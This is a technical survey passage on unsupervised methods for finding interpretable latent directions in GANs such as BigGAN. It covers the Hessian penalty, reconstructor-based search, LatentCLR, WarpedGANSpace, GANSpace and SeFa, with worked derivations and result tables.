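**One pixel, z₁z₂.** Let z₁ be the strength of the light and z₂ the lightness of a surface, so that the pixel's value is their product. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Turning the axes by an angle θ changes the off-diagonal entry from 1 to cos 2θ, so the penalty (leaving out η⁴) is

2 cos² 2θ

It is 2 along the original axes and 0 at 45 degrees, the rotation that removed the interaction from the toy generator, so the search would choose the 45-degree axes. But each of these changes the light and the surface together, unlike the original axes, which a person could name. For example, a step of 1 from z = (1, 2) along the first new axis leads to about (1.71, 2.71), a brighter light on a paler surface.

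The same thing can happen with whole pictures. If a one-dimensional picture's brightness rises evenly from left to right, and t sets its position and s its scale, the pixel at place p has the value s(p − t) = sp − st. Scale and position interact through the term −st, which is the same in every pixel, so rotating the s and t axes by 45 degrees removes the interaction from all of them. The search would return two directions that each mix zooming and shifting.

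**Two pixels, z₁z₂ and z₁² − z₂².** The second pixel's Hessian is already diagonal, with entries 2 and −2. Turning the axes by θ gives it an off-diagonal entry of −2 sin 2θ, so the two penalties are 2 cos² 2θ and 8 sin² 2θ. The first is zero only at 45 degrees and the second only at 0 or 90, so no rotation satisfies both. (Two symmetric matrices share a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors only if multiplying them in either order gives the same result, and these two do not.) The search has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how it combines the pixels:

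| Turn of the axes | Penalty, first pixel | Penalty, second pixel | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 13.3° | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 45° | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Taking the mean favours the original axes, because the second pixel curves more strongly and so has more weight. Taking the maximum favours a rotation of about 13 degrees, where neither pixel's penalty is zero. If we halve the second pixel's values, its penalty becomes 2 sin² 2θ and the mean is 1 at every angle, so it no longer favours any axes. The directions selected can therefore depend on the contrast of the pixels and on the choice between mean and maximum, which Peebles and colleagues did not test.

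The conflict is far larger for a real BigGAN, where a rotation of the 120-dimensional space has 7,140 free angles but the Hessians of a single 128×128 image contain about 351 million distinct off-diagonal entries. Unless the Hessians share much of their structure, one rotation can set only a small fraction of these entries to zero.

If the generator in the one-dimensional picture applies the shift after the rescaling, the pixel at place p becomes sp − t. This generator is linear in s and t, so the penalty is the same for every choice of axes and A stays at its random starting value. Someone looking at the picture would still say that zoom and position are the natural axes. Any preference the search shows in BigGAN must therefore come from BigGAN's nonlinearity.

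The search therefore blends zooming and shifting in one version of the picture and has no preference in the other. If it still finds a clean zoom in BigGAN, that result depends on how this generator curves, since the penalty alone does not guarantee it.

### How far apart the compared images are

The estimator replaces second derivatives with differences between three images, so the derivation above is exact only if the images are close together in latent space. For the search, the three latent vectors are z + ηAw and the two points on either side of it at a displacement of ±εηAv, where v is a vector of random signs. Av adds up all 120 columns with random signs, so its length is √120, or about 11, and the displacement has length

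ε |η| √120

Peebles and colleagues don't give a separate ε for BigGAN. If the search also uses their usual 0.1, the displacement is about 1.1 when η is 1, 2.7 when it is 2.5 and 5.5 when it is 5. The typical length of z is √120, or about 11, so the largest displacement is half the length of the latent vector and about a third of the distance between two independently drawn latent vectors, about 15.5. In the ProGAN training, which has no η, the displacement was always a tenth of the typical length of z.

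At the large values of η, which dominate the objective, the estimator thus compares pictures that may look quite different, and it measures curvature averaged over a wide region instead of curvature at a point. This matters less than one might expect. Suppose that F really is a sum of functions fₖ, each of one entry of w. Then the difference the estimator computes is

Σ [fₖ(wₖ + ε) − 2fₖ(wₖ) + fₖ(wₖ − ε)] / ε²

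for any choice of signs in v, because swapping the sign of one entry only swaps its first and last terms. The variance over v is exactly zero for any ε, however large. An additive generator still passes.

For a generator that is not additive, the variance depends almost entirely on interactions between pairs of columns when ε is small, but interactions among four or more columns also contribute when ε is large. For example, the function w₁w₂w₃w₄ has a Hessian of zeros at the origin, but the estimator there gives +2ε² or −2ε² depending on the signs in v, so the variance is positive. With a large ε, the search would balance these higher-order interactions against the pairwise ones, and the sum-of-squares identity, which covers only pairs, would describe it only approximately.

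A wide finite-difference step may even be useful here, because people edit images with steps of 3 or 5, and a direction whose effect stays independent over that distance is more useful than one whose effect is independent only at a point. But if ε is 0.1, the result is only loosely a diagonalised Hessian.

### Golden retrievers and churches

Peebles and colleagues ran the search twice, once with BigGAN restricted to golden retrievers and once to churches. Each run therefore has its own matrix of directions, whereas the directions of Jahanian and colleagues had to work for all 1,000 categories. Peebles and colleagues selected six directions and showed each as a row of images, with η moving from one end of a range to the other.

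| Category | Direction | Range of η shown |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retrievers | Rotation | −3 to 3 |
| Golden retrievers | Zoom | −5 to 5 |
| Golden retrievers | Nose shape ("smoosh nose") | −3 to 3 |
| Churches | Rotation | −3 to 3 in the preprint |
| Churches | Zoom | −5 to 5 |
| Churches | Colour | −5 to 5 |

The conference version by Peebles and colleagues describes the ranges slightly differently, with the shorter range used only for the dogs' rotation and nose shape. It also labels the colour direction "grayscale" instead of the preprint's "colorization", so the direction presumably runs between a coloured picture and a grey one.

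Separate searches in the two categories both found rotation and zoom. The nose direction is more surprising because it changes one small part of the dog, and nobody would have found it by programming a simple edit, as one can with zoom.

The directions are not fully disentangled. Peebles and colleagues note that extreme zooms on golden retrievers can change the background substantially, which is not surprising at η = 5, far outside the usual range of samples. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* shows the same zoom over a smaller range, from −2.5 to 2.5, and finds that the dog also turns as it grows. This evidence comes from a paper proposing a rival method and rests on a few pictures, but the one-dimensional example above shows why such blends are possible.

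The conference version also reports that the learned directions control fine details less well than some single entries of z do. But in a test on six sampled dogs, the learned rotation aligned the dogs better than both Voynov and Babenko's rotation direction and one of BigGAN's own axes.

### Good directions in the first columns

Peebles and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting matrices and were surprised that some of the more interesting and effective directions, including rotation, consistently appeared in the first several columns of A. If position were random, a given direction would appear in the first ten of the 120 columns one time in twelve.

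Gram-Schmidt may explain why the strongest directions tend to end up in the early columns, since it is the only step in the published description that depends on a column's position. The objective draws the column at random and penalises all pairs alike, so reordering the columns leaves it unchanged. The random start has no preferred order either. Gram-Schmidt keeps the direction of the first column and adjusts each later column to be orthogonal to the ones before it. An update to column 1 can therefore change all the others, but an update to column 100 cannot change column 1. The early columns may settle sooner for this reason, which would tend to place the strongest directions there. One could test this conjecture by replacing Gram-Schmidt with a method that treats all columns alike.

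The recurrence of the same directions across runs suggests that the search finds something in BigGAN rather than just reflecting its random start. It also lets a person looking for good directions begin with the first few columns instead of inspecting all 120. The paper gives no measure, such as cosine similarity, of how closely the recurring directions matched from run to run.

### The evidence for the BigGAN directions

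Peebles and colleagues give no numerical score for their BigGAN directions. They report perceptual path length and FID for ProGAN, but these metrics cannot measure the quality of directions found in a frozen generator. Neither depends on the choice of axes, so every A, including the random initial matrix, would have the same scores.

For ProGAN, the paper computes the share of Hessians whose largest entry is on the diagonal. Comparing this share, and the penalty itself, between the learned A and a random one on BigGAN would show how much of the interaction a rotation can remove, which the derivation leaves open. It would also help to know how many of the 120 columns have an effect that a person can name, because the paper shows three per category, and three good columns in total would be a very different result from sixty.

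The best numerical evidence comes from a later search with a different criterion. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* uses the same kind of orthonormal matrix on a frozen BigGAN, but penalises columns whose effects on the image overlap and fixes η at 1. The rotation and nose directions it found for the golden retriever each had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the corresponding Hessian penalty directions. Two random directions in a 120-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.09, so chance does not explain this agreement.

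The later search also uses ε = 0.1, but with η = 1 its displacement is about 1.1 rather than up to 5.5, and it gives no extra weight to extreme steps. It still found nearly the same rotation, which suggests that the wide range of η in the Hessian penalty search did not distort the strongest directions much. Since the two criteria differ, the directions probably reflect the structure of BigGAN more than either penalty. The later paper suggests that the similarity may come from a limitation of the pretrained generator. It also reports a better zoom than the Hessian penalty's, so the two searches did not agree on everything.

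## Distinguishable effects: Voynov and Babenko's method and its successors

Voynov and Babenko's search, which Peebles and colleagues adapted, uses a second network, the reconstructor, to predict which direction separates two generated images. A set of directions is considered good if the reconstructor usually predicts the right one.

### The image pair and the loss

The direction matrix A has K columns. Each training example starts with a random latent vector z, a column number k drawn uniformly from 1 to K, and a step size ε drawn uniformly between −6 and 6. Voynov and Babenko raise any step shorter than 0.5 to 0.5, because smaller steps hardly change the picture. The generator produces G(z) and G(z + εaₖ), where aₖ is column k. The reconstructor takes both images, stacked as six colour channels, and gives two outputs: a probability for each of the K directions and an estimate ε̂ of the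 signed step. The loss for the pair is

−log p(k) + 0.25 |ε − ε̂|

where p(k) is the probability given to the correct direction. The first term is the cross-entropy and the second is the regression term. If the reconstructor gives the correct direction a probability of 0.7 and estimates a step of 3 as 2.5, the loss is 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.48. With 120 directions, a reconstructor that spread its probability evenly would have a cross-entropy of log 120, or 4.79.

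Each update changes both the reconstructor and A. The generator's weights stay fixed, but gradients pass through it to A. The reconstructor gets better at telling the current directions apart, while A moves towards directions that are easier to tell apart. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, A started as the identity matrix. One of its columns at first changed which digit appeared, but by the end of training it changed only stroke thickness.

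For BigGAN, Voynov and Babenko used 120 directions and trained for 100,000 updates with 32 image pairs each. They used ResNet-18, a moderately sized image network, as the reconstructor. For MNIST and small pictures of anime faces, they used LeNet, a much smaller network from the 1990s.

### Restricting the columns of A

If the columns can have any length, they grow very long. When a shift c is much longer than z, G(z + c) is almost the same picture for every z. The reconstructor then only has to recognise K fixed pictures, which is easy, and the directions are useless for editing.

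Voynov and Babenko therefore tried two restrictions. One gives every column length 1 but leaves the angles between columns free, so columns can be nearly parallel and K can exceed the number of latent entries. The other makes the columns orthonormal, which prevents them from being nearly parallel and limits K to the number of latent entries, though perpendicular directions can still have similar effects on the image. Both restrictions gave similar sets of interpretable directions. Unit-length columns generally gave more of them, but orthonormal columns gave a more varied set on BigGAN and anime faces, so the experiments on those two generators use orthonormal columns.

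To keep A orthonormal during training, they write it as the first K columns of a matrix exponential,

exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

where S is skew-symmetric, meaning that Sᵀ = −S. The transpose of exp(S) is then exp(−S), and the product of the two is the identity, so the columns are orthonormal whatever the entries of S. For two latent entries, the S with rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0) gives a rotation by the angle θ. For 120 entries, S has 7,140 free numbers, and the optimiser can change them without any constraint. Unlike the Gram-Schmidt procedure in the Hessian penalty search, this gives no column priority over the others.

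### RCA and MOS

Reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) is the share of image pairs whose direction the reconstructor identifies correctly. To measure RCA for random directions or coordinate axes, Voynov and Babenko fix A to those directions and train only the reconstructor.

The mean opinion score (MOS) comes from the two-question test of interpretability. Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged each direction from images generated at shifts from −8 to 8 along it. A direction scored 1 if the assessor answered yes to both questions and 0 otherwise, and MOS is the average over assessors and directions. The table covers an MNIST generator, an anime face generator, and a ProGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs.

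| Directions | MNIST, RCA | MNIST, MOS | Anime Faces, RCA | Anime Faces, MOS | CelebA-HQ, RCA | CelebA-HQ, MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Learned | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Training raised RCA on every dataset. It raised MOS substantially on MNIST and anime faces but barely on CelebA-HQ, where the learned directions scored 0.30 and random ones 0.29. High accuracy does not guarantee interpretability. The reconstructor identified random directions in the anime generator 85% of the time, but the assessors found none of them interpretable.

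Voynov and Babenko also devised a score that needs no human assessors. They train a classifier to tell images shifted by +6 along a direction from images shifted by −6, use it to label real images, train a second classifier on those labels, and test the second classifier on the shifted images. It should do well if the direction changes a natural factor such as stroke thickness. On BigGAN the average score was 0.71 for both learned and random directions, so it separates them poorly there. They used the score to sort the directions before inspecting them by eye, which took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions.

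### Sums and differences

Voynov and Babenko reason that if the reconstructor is accurate, the directions do not interfere, and so each of them "hopefully" affects a single factor. But directions can be easy to distinguish even if each affects several factors. Suppose a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, where a step along a turns the object by 10 degrees without changing its colour, and a step along b raises its redness by 10 points without turning it. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also perpendicular unit vectors. If the effects add, a step along either one turns the object by about 7 degrees, but the first raises its redness by about 7 points and the second lowers it by the same amount. A reconstructor could therefore tell them apart, although each changes both rotation and colour.

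| A step of 2 along | Rotation | Redness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 20° | 0 |
| b | 0° | +20 |
| (a + b)/√2 | 14° | +14 |
| (a − b)/√2 | 14° | −14 |

A reconstructor can distinguish a from b by which of the two quantities changed, and the sum from the difference by whether they changed with the same sign or opposite signs. It can do both without error and recover the step size in each case, so the loss can reach zero for either pair, even though only a and b are disentangled.

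The same problem arises with more than two factors. If different latent vectors always gave different images, a perfect reconstructor could recover both latent vectors from a pair of images and subtract one from the other. Any matrix whose columns lie along different lines, including a random one, would then have zero loss. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2020) uses a similar term to train GANs and relates it to mutual information. When directions are drawn uniformly, log K minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information between the index k and the image pair. That information cannot exceed log K, and every set of directions that can be distinguished without error reaches this limit. The paper therefore defines good directions as ones that a network can learn to recognise from few image pairs, and its evaluation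 trains on as little as 1% of 10,000 pairs. The search in a frozen generator has no such restriction, since it produces new pairs throughout training.

The images may provide a reason to prefer directions that each change a single factor. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, took a generator of rendered rooms in which one latent entry set the wall colour and another set the floor colour. Rotating the two axes left them statistically independent but made each change both colours. They then moved along the rotated axes in small steps and added up the changes in the image, measured with a neural network's features. The total had local minima exactly where the axes lined up with the single colours. The reconstructor's loss does not include this quantity, so any preference for single factors must come from the reconstructor's limits or the generator's behaviour.

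### What might favour single factors in practice

One such influence is a difference in visibility. Suppose the rotation is obvious and the colour change so faint that the reconstructor usually misses it. The reconstructor can still easily tell a from b, because only a turns the object. The sum and the difference both turn it and differ only in the faint colour change, so the reconstructor would often confuse them. The loss is then lower for the unmixed pair. But this separates strong effects from weak ones, and a strong effect may itself combine several factors.

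Uneven rates of change may also help. Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, note that the same step may turn the camera by 10 degrees in one region of latent space and by 5 in another. A direction that mixes two factors then changes them in different proportions at different places, while a single-factor direction always changes the same thing. Ren and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN2, a later GAN, trained on rendered rooms, using their own method, DisCo, which replaces the classifier with a contrastive loss. The loss settled at 0.55 when the directions were fixed to single factors and at 0.73 when they were fixed to mixtures. When the researchers let the mixed directions change, the loss fell to 0.53, and they report that the directions went back to single factors. This is the most direct evidence that training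 favors single-factor directions over mixtures in practice, though it comes from one simple dataset and a different loss.

A weak reconstructor might help too, because it could miss the subtle cues that separate mixtures. When Ren and colleagues replaced their 4-million-parameter encoder with a ResNet-50, which has 25.5 million parameters, the mutual information gap (MIG) fell from 0.56 to 0.03. MIG measures how much more one entry of a representation reveals about a factor than the next best entry does, and its ideal value is 1. Ren and colleagues conclude that a powerful encoder makes mixed solutions possible. However, the loss also rose from 0.55 to 0.73, and a network exploiting mixtures should have reached a loss at least as low as the smaller encoder's, so the large encoder may simply have trained badly.

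*Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (Schön, Selvan and Petersen, 2022) provides better evidence on this point. The researchers ran Voynov and Babenko's method on a GAN and a variational autoencoder trained on chest CT scans. With 100 directions in the GAN, a ResNet reconstructor reached an RCA of 95% and a LeNet reconstructor 93%, but more of the directions found with LeNet were easy to interpret. One of the researchers, who had no formal training in reading medical images, judged interpretability. Every configuration found the same eight effects, including rotation, body width and position along the spine, though the effects were mixed together to varying degrees.

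The regression term has a different role. It does nothing to separate a sum from a difference, since the step size is equally readable in both. It does stop directions from sending every image to one fixed picture, because the reconstructor cannot read the size of the step from a picture that is always the same. Voynov and Babenko varied its weight on MNIST:

| Weight of the regression term | MOS | RCA |
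|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Without the term, some directions collapsed in this way even though their columns had length 1. With a weight of 2, most directions became similar, for example by all zooming. RCA was 0.88 at weights of both 0 and 0.25, while MOS rose from 0.27 to 0.47, so RCA could not have been used to choose the weight.

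The number of directions had the largest effect on BigGAN:

| Number of directions K | 15 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| MOS | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Interpretable directions | 5 | 9 | 23 | 68 | 83 |

Voynov and Babenko explain that when there are few directions, they are easy to tell apart even if each mixes several factors, so the loss does little to separate those factors. Schön and colleagues also saw less mixing with 100 directions than with 32. But on MNIST, raising the number of directions K from 16 to 128 left MOS at around 0.5, so adding directions doesn't always help.

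Another possible explanation is the way BigGAN feeds z into its layers. If these searches also started from the identity matrix, the one with 15 directions started from 15 entries of z that feed the first layer and so affect everything after it. Larger searches would include entries that feed later blocks, many of which already have clean effects. This can't fully explain the increase, though, because going from 60 to 90 directions added 45 interpretable directions but only 30 columns, so some of the gain must have come from the other 60. The counts also include duplicates, which became common as K grew, so the 83 interpretable directions represent fewer than 83 different effects.

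Datasets with known factors give a stricter test. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, ran the method on StyleGAN2 generators for four such datasets and found that it did not reliably recover the factors, with average MIG between 0.07 and 0.16. They suggest this may be because they searched for only 10 directions. They also trained for 5,000 iterations, compared with 100,000 or more in the original experiments. The result therefore shows only that the method can fail badly with few directions and short training.

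### LatentCLR

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, keep the idea of distinguishable effects but do without the reconstructor. They take N latent vectors and apply each of K edits to each of them. For image i and edit k, they compute the features of the edited image at an intermediate layer of the generator and subtract the features of the unedited image. The result, fᵢₖ, describes only what the edit changed. The loss for each fᵢₖ is

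−log (S_same / S_other)

S_same = Σ exp(cos(fᵢₖ, fⱼₖ)/τ), summed over the other images j ≠ i

S_other = Σ exp(cos(fᵢₖ, fⱼₗ)/τ), summed over all images j and all other edits l ≠ k

Here cos is the cosine between two feature changes, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is low when an edit changes the features in the same way on every image and differently from the other edits. For example, take two images, two edits and τ = 1, and suppose each edit has the same effect on both images. The loss is −log(2.72/2) = −0.31 if the two edits have perpendicular effects, and log 2 = 0.69 if they have identical effects.

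Opposite effects would lower the loss further, to −1.31, but more than two effects cannot all be opposite to one another. The lowest cosine that every pair among K effects can share is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.03 for the 32 edits used on BigGAN. With that many edits, the loss pushes the effects to be almost perpendicular.

This only partly solves the problem of sums and differences. If a and b change the features in perpendicular ways by equal amounts, the effects of their sum and difference are also perpendicular, and the loss is the same for both pairs. If the effects of a and b are still perpendicular but a changes the features three times as much as b, the cosine between the effects of the sum and the difference is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, and the loss is clearly lower for a and b. For small steps, the loss is therefore lower for directions with perpendicular effects, and these are single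 factors only if the factors have perpendicular effects on that layer.

In LatentCLR, the direction of an edit can be fixed or depend on z. Yüksel and colleagues tried three kinds of edit, all of which move z by a chosen distance α. The global version moves every z in the same direction. The linear version multiplies z by a learned matrix to get the direction, and the nonlinear version computes it from z with a small neural network. The global version was enough to find zoom, rotation and background removal in BigGAN. On a generator of faces, the nonlinear version found three different kinds of smile.

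They trained the BigGAN edits on a single category, the bulbul, a songbird, in about 20 minutes on two graphics cards. In a study, 100 online participants on average called 14.4 of the 32 directions semantically meaningful, answered "maybe" for 10.0 and said no to 6.2. The published share of about 80% includes the "maybe" answers, and clear yes answers alone amount to 45%.

Ren and colleagues compared a contrastive loss with a classification loss in DisCo, on rendered rooms with one random seed. The contrastive version had a MIG of 0.56, while a version that classified the direction from the same feature differences had a MIG of 0.002. DisCo also includes a term that pushes each direction to change only one entry of the encoder's output, and removing it cut MIG from 0.55 to 0.13 in a separate test. MIG is computed from that same output, so the term partly optimizes the metric.

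### WarpedGANSpace

A straight direction applies the same shift everywhere in latent space. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, argue that the direction for a given effect may differ from place to place, and learn curved paths instead. For each path, they define a function f that assigns a height to every point of latent space:

f(z) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

Each term is a smooth bump centred on a learned point sᵢ, with height αᵢ and a width that shrinks as γᵢ grows. The bumps come in pairs with equal γ and opposite heights. The edit moves z a distance ε in the direction of the gradient of f. A longer edit repeats small steps and recomputes the gradient at each new point, so the path bends.

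For example, if there is a hill at (1, 0) and a hollow at (−1, 0), each with γ = 0.5, the gradient at z = (0, 1) points along (1, 0). At z = (1, 1), it points along (0.30, −0.95), almost straight towards the top of the hill. With γ = 0.001, the bumps are so wide that the direction is practically (1, 0) at both points. Very small values of γ therefore produce straight directions like those of Voynov and Babenko's method.

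The training is otherwise the same. A reconstructor takes the image pair and predicts which function produced the step and how large the step was, and the loss adjusts the centres, heights and widths. Reconstructor accuracy rose on every generator that Tzelepis and colleagues compared, for example from 85% to 92.6% on BigGAN. This doesn't show that the curved paths are cleaner, because higher accuracy is expected when the family of paths includes straight lines as a special case, and mixtures of factors can also be easy to recognise. But when Ren and colleagues added a different kind of flexibility, replacing straight directions with a small network that computes them, MIG fell from 0.24 to 0.17 in StyleGAN2's input space. They suggest that directions that depend on z need extra assumptions or supervision.

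### Diffusion and flow models

Dalva and Yanardag's NoiseCLR (2024) applied LatentCLR's loss to diffusion models. It aims for directions that change the model's prediction at a generation step in the same way on different images. *SCALEX* (2025) points out that a person still has to inspect NoiseCLR's directions to name them. *DiffEx* (2025) applies a contrastive loss to an encoder's latent space and penalizes correlations between directions, to find which visual features a classifier of cell images relies on.

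Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, used the same idea to steer robots controlled by diffusion or flow models. They learned 64 directions without labels, measured how far each one moved the robot's gripper, and then combined directions to reach a given target. On 62 simulated tasks that one such robot model usually failed, its success rate rose from 5.3% to 20.6%, while 64 random directions gave 4.9%. Mixing is less of a problem here, because the target determines how strongly to apply each direction, and the sum and difference of two directions can reach the same targets as the two directions themselves.

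## Largest effect on early layers: the closed-form methods GANSpace and SeFa

Voynov and Babenko's method and its successors require training on many generated images. GANSpace and SeFa need no training because they use only the generator's first layer, which multiplies the latent vector by a matrix. Both find the directions that change this layer's output most. SeFa calculates them directly from the layer's weights, while GANSpace estimates them from random samples.

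### GANSpace on BigGAN

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to y, the output of BigGAN-deep's first linear layer, because z varies equally in every direction and y is the first point in the network where some directions vary more than others. They also tried later layers, which gave less useful controls.

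For the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the category, draw a million random latent vectors z and compute the first layer's output y for each.
2. Run PCA on the outputs. This gives their mean μ and a list of perpendicular unit vectors p₁, p₂ and so on, in order of decreasing variance.
3. Draw a fresh set of random z and compute the coordinate xₖ = pₖᵀ(y − μ) of each output along each component.
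4. For each k, find the latent vector uₖ that minimises the sum of ‖uₖxₖ − z‖² over the samples.

Step 4 is a linear regression, necessary because pₖ is a direction in the space of the layer's 32,768 output features, while an edit has to change z. The whole computation took Härkönen and colleagues about an hour and a half on a high-end desktop computer.

### Layer-wise edits through skip-z

Moving z along uₖ changes the first layer's output, but skip-z also sends the changed z to every later block. In the 512-pixel BigGAN-deep, z enters at the first linear layer and at each of the 14 residual blocks. Härkönen and colleagues feed different vectors to these layers. For example, they can feed z + αuₖ to the last nine blocks and the original z to everything before them.

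Unlike StyleGAN, BigGAN was not trained on such mismatched inputs. Härkönen and colleagues judged BigGAN's layer-wise controls "more entangled" than StyleGAN's but still useful.

PCA picks uₖ for its effect on the first layer, but an edit restricted to the last nine blocks leaves that layer unchanged, so the criterion cannot explain why such an edit works. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the GANSpace paper made a similar objection, that the interpretable results might come from the layer-wise editing rather than from PCA. The reviewer asked for a comparison with random directions or coordinate axes under the same layer-wise editing, and wrote after the rebuttal that it had not addressed the point.

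The reviewer also noted that the number of candidate edits grows with the square of the number of layers. With 128 directions and 120 possible ranges of consecutive inputs, there are 15,360 edits to look through.

In BigGAN-deep images of ducks, Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first ten principal coordinates and randomised the rest, then did the reverse. The two tests separated content from style, while the same tests with ten random directions did not. This shows that the leading components matter as a group, but not that each one controls a single factor.

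### SeFa

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, begin with the formula for the first layer, y = Wz + b, where W is the weight matrix and b a constant vector. An edit changes the output to

W(z + αn) + b = y + αWn

The change αWn does not depend on z, so the edit shifts the first-layer features of every image by the same amount. If Wn is zero, the edit has no effect on this layer. SeFa (short for semantic factorization) looks for the unit vector n that makes Wn longest:

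maximise ‖Wn‖² = nᵀWᵀWn, subject to nᵀn = 1

Setting the derivative of nᵀWᵀWn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero gives WᵀWn = λn. So n must be an eigenvector of WᵀW, and the squared length of Wn is its eigenvalue λ. SeFa returns the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. Shen and Zhou's formal problem for k directions requires only that each has length 1, so k copies of the top eigenvector would solve it. They pick different eigenvectors to keep the directions distinct, and requiring perpendicular directions would lead to the same choice.

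For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then WᵀW has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It maps (1, 1) to (9, 9) and (1, −1) to itself, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The corresponding unit eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A step of length 1 changes the output by a vector of length 3 along the first eigenvector and length 1 along the second. The same step along the first coordinate axis changes the output by (2, 1), which has length 2.24.

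Because the layer is linear, its Jacobian is W. A small step of fixed length changes a function's output most along the top eigenvector of JᵀJ, where J is the function's Jacobian. SeFa applies this rule to the output of the first layer instead of the image.

### The weights SeFa uses for BigGAN, and row normalisation

For BigGAN, SeFa can use the weights of the first layer and those that compute each block's gains and biases. Shen and Zhou use only the part of these weights that multiplies z, not the part that multiplies the class embedding. To cover several layers, SeFa stacks their matrices vertically, so WᵀW becomes the sum of the layers' products WₗᵀWₗ.

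The result depends on how z enters the generator. The original BigGAN cuts z into chunks, so the stacked WᵀW splits into 20×20 blocks, and each eigenvector changes only one chunk unless two chunks share an eigenvalue. BigGAN-deep does not cut z into chunks, so the stacked matrix gives directions that trade off their effects on different layers.

As Zhang and Schomaker (2022) point out in *OptGAN*, implementations of SeFa usually normalise the weights first. Row normalisation divides the weights of each output feature by their length, so that every feature counts equally, whatever the size of its weights. This doesn't change the directions in the example above, because both rows have length √5. But if the rows are (3, 0) and (1, 1), the top direction is (0.99, 0.11) without normalisation and (0.92, 0.38) with it. Normalising makes some sense for BigGAN, because the next block starts by rescaling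 its input channels, which removes much of the difference in scale.

### Why the two methods agree in BigGAN-deep

At BigGAN-deep's first layer, GANSpace and SeFa without row normalisation have the same solution. The derivation below comes from neither paper.

With the category fixed, y − μ = Wz. The entries of z are independent and have variance 1, so the covariance matrix of y is WWᵀ, and the principal components are its eigenvectors. Now take a SeFa direction n, with WᵀWn = σ²n. The number σ, the length of Wn, is called a singular value of W. Multiplying both sides by W gives

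WWᵀ(Wn) = σ²(Wn)

So Wn is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the same eigenvalue, and the principal component is p = Wn/σ. The order also matches, since both methods put the largest σ first. The coordinate along this component is

x = pᵀWz = nᵀWᵀWz/σ = σnᵀz

which is σ times the component of z along n. The regression then has the solution

u = E[xz] / E[x²] = σn / σ² = n/σ

GANSpace's vector therefore points along SeFa's direction but has length 1/σ. In the worked example, the two methods give:

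| Length of Wn | SeFa's direction | GANSpace's vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.24) |
| 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The difference in length has no effect in the GANSpace interface, which measures steps in standard deviations of x. One standard deviation is σ, so one unit on the slider moves z by exactly n.

The derivation requires only that the entries of z be uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance, so z doesn't have to be normally distributed. StyleGAN doesn't meet this condition because a learned network first transforms z into a vector that varies more in some directions than in others. GANSpace runs PCA on the transformed vectors, while SeFa decomposes the weights that act on them, so the two can give different directions. Shen and Zhou compared the methods on StyleGAN and found SeFa better, but this result does not apply to BigGAN-deep's first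 layer.

Row normalisation also breaks the equality. The variance of each output feature is the squared length of its row, so SeFa with normalised rows matches GANSpace applied to features rescaled to variance 1.

Zhang and Schomaker tested whether GANSpace and SeFa agree on DiverGAN, a text-to-image generator. They ran GANSpace on its first layer with 10,000 samples and got almost the same directions as SeFa. Some had the opposite sign, which doesn't matter because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. On the two datasets they compared, they used a step of 3 for SeFa but multipliers of 20 and 9 for GANSpace, which is consistent with GANSpace's vectors being shorter by a factor of σ.

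Their explanation is that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, with each row of W as a data point. Unlike SeFa, PCA first subtracts the mean of each column, which can change the result. In the worked example, subtraction leaves the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the direction (1, 1) has no effect and (1, −1) comes first. The approximation is good only if the column means are close to zero, as they may be in a layer with thousands of rows.

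*GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli, 2020) also gives evidence against the agreement. It compares GANSpace's directions with the right singular vectors of W, which are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, and reports that GANSpace's directions are not perpendicular and often repeat an effect. Over the first 50 directions, a step of 3 changed the image by an average perceptual distance of 0.033 with GANSpace and 0.054 with the singular vectors. The distances would have been equal if both methods had found the same directions.

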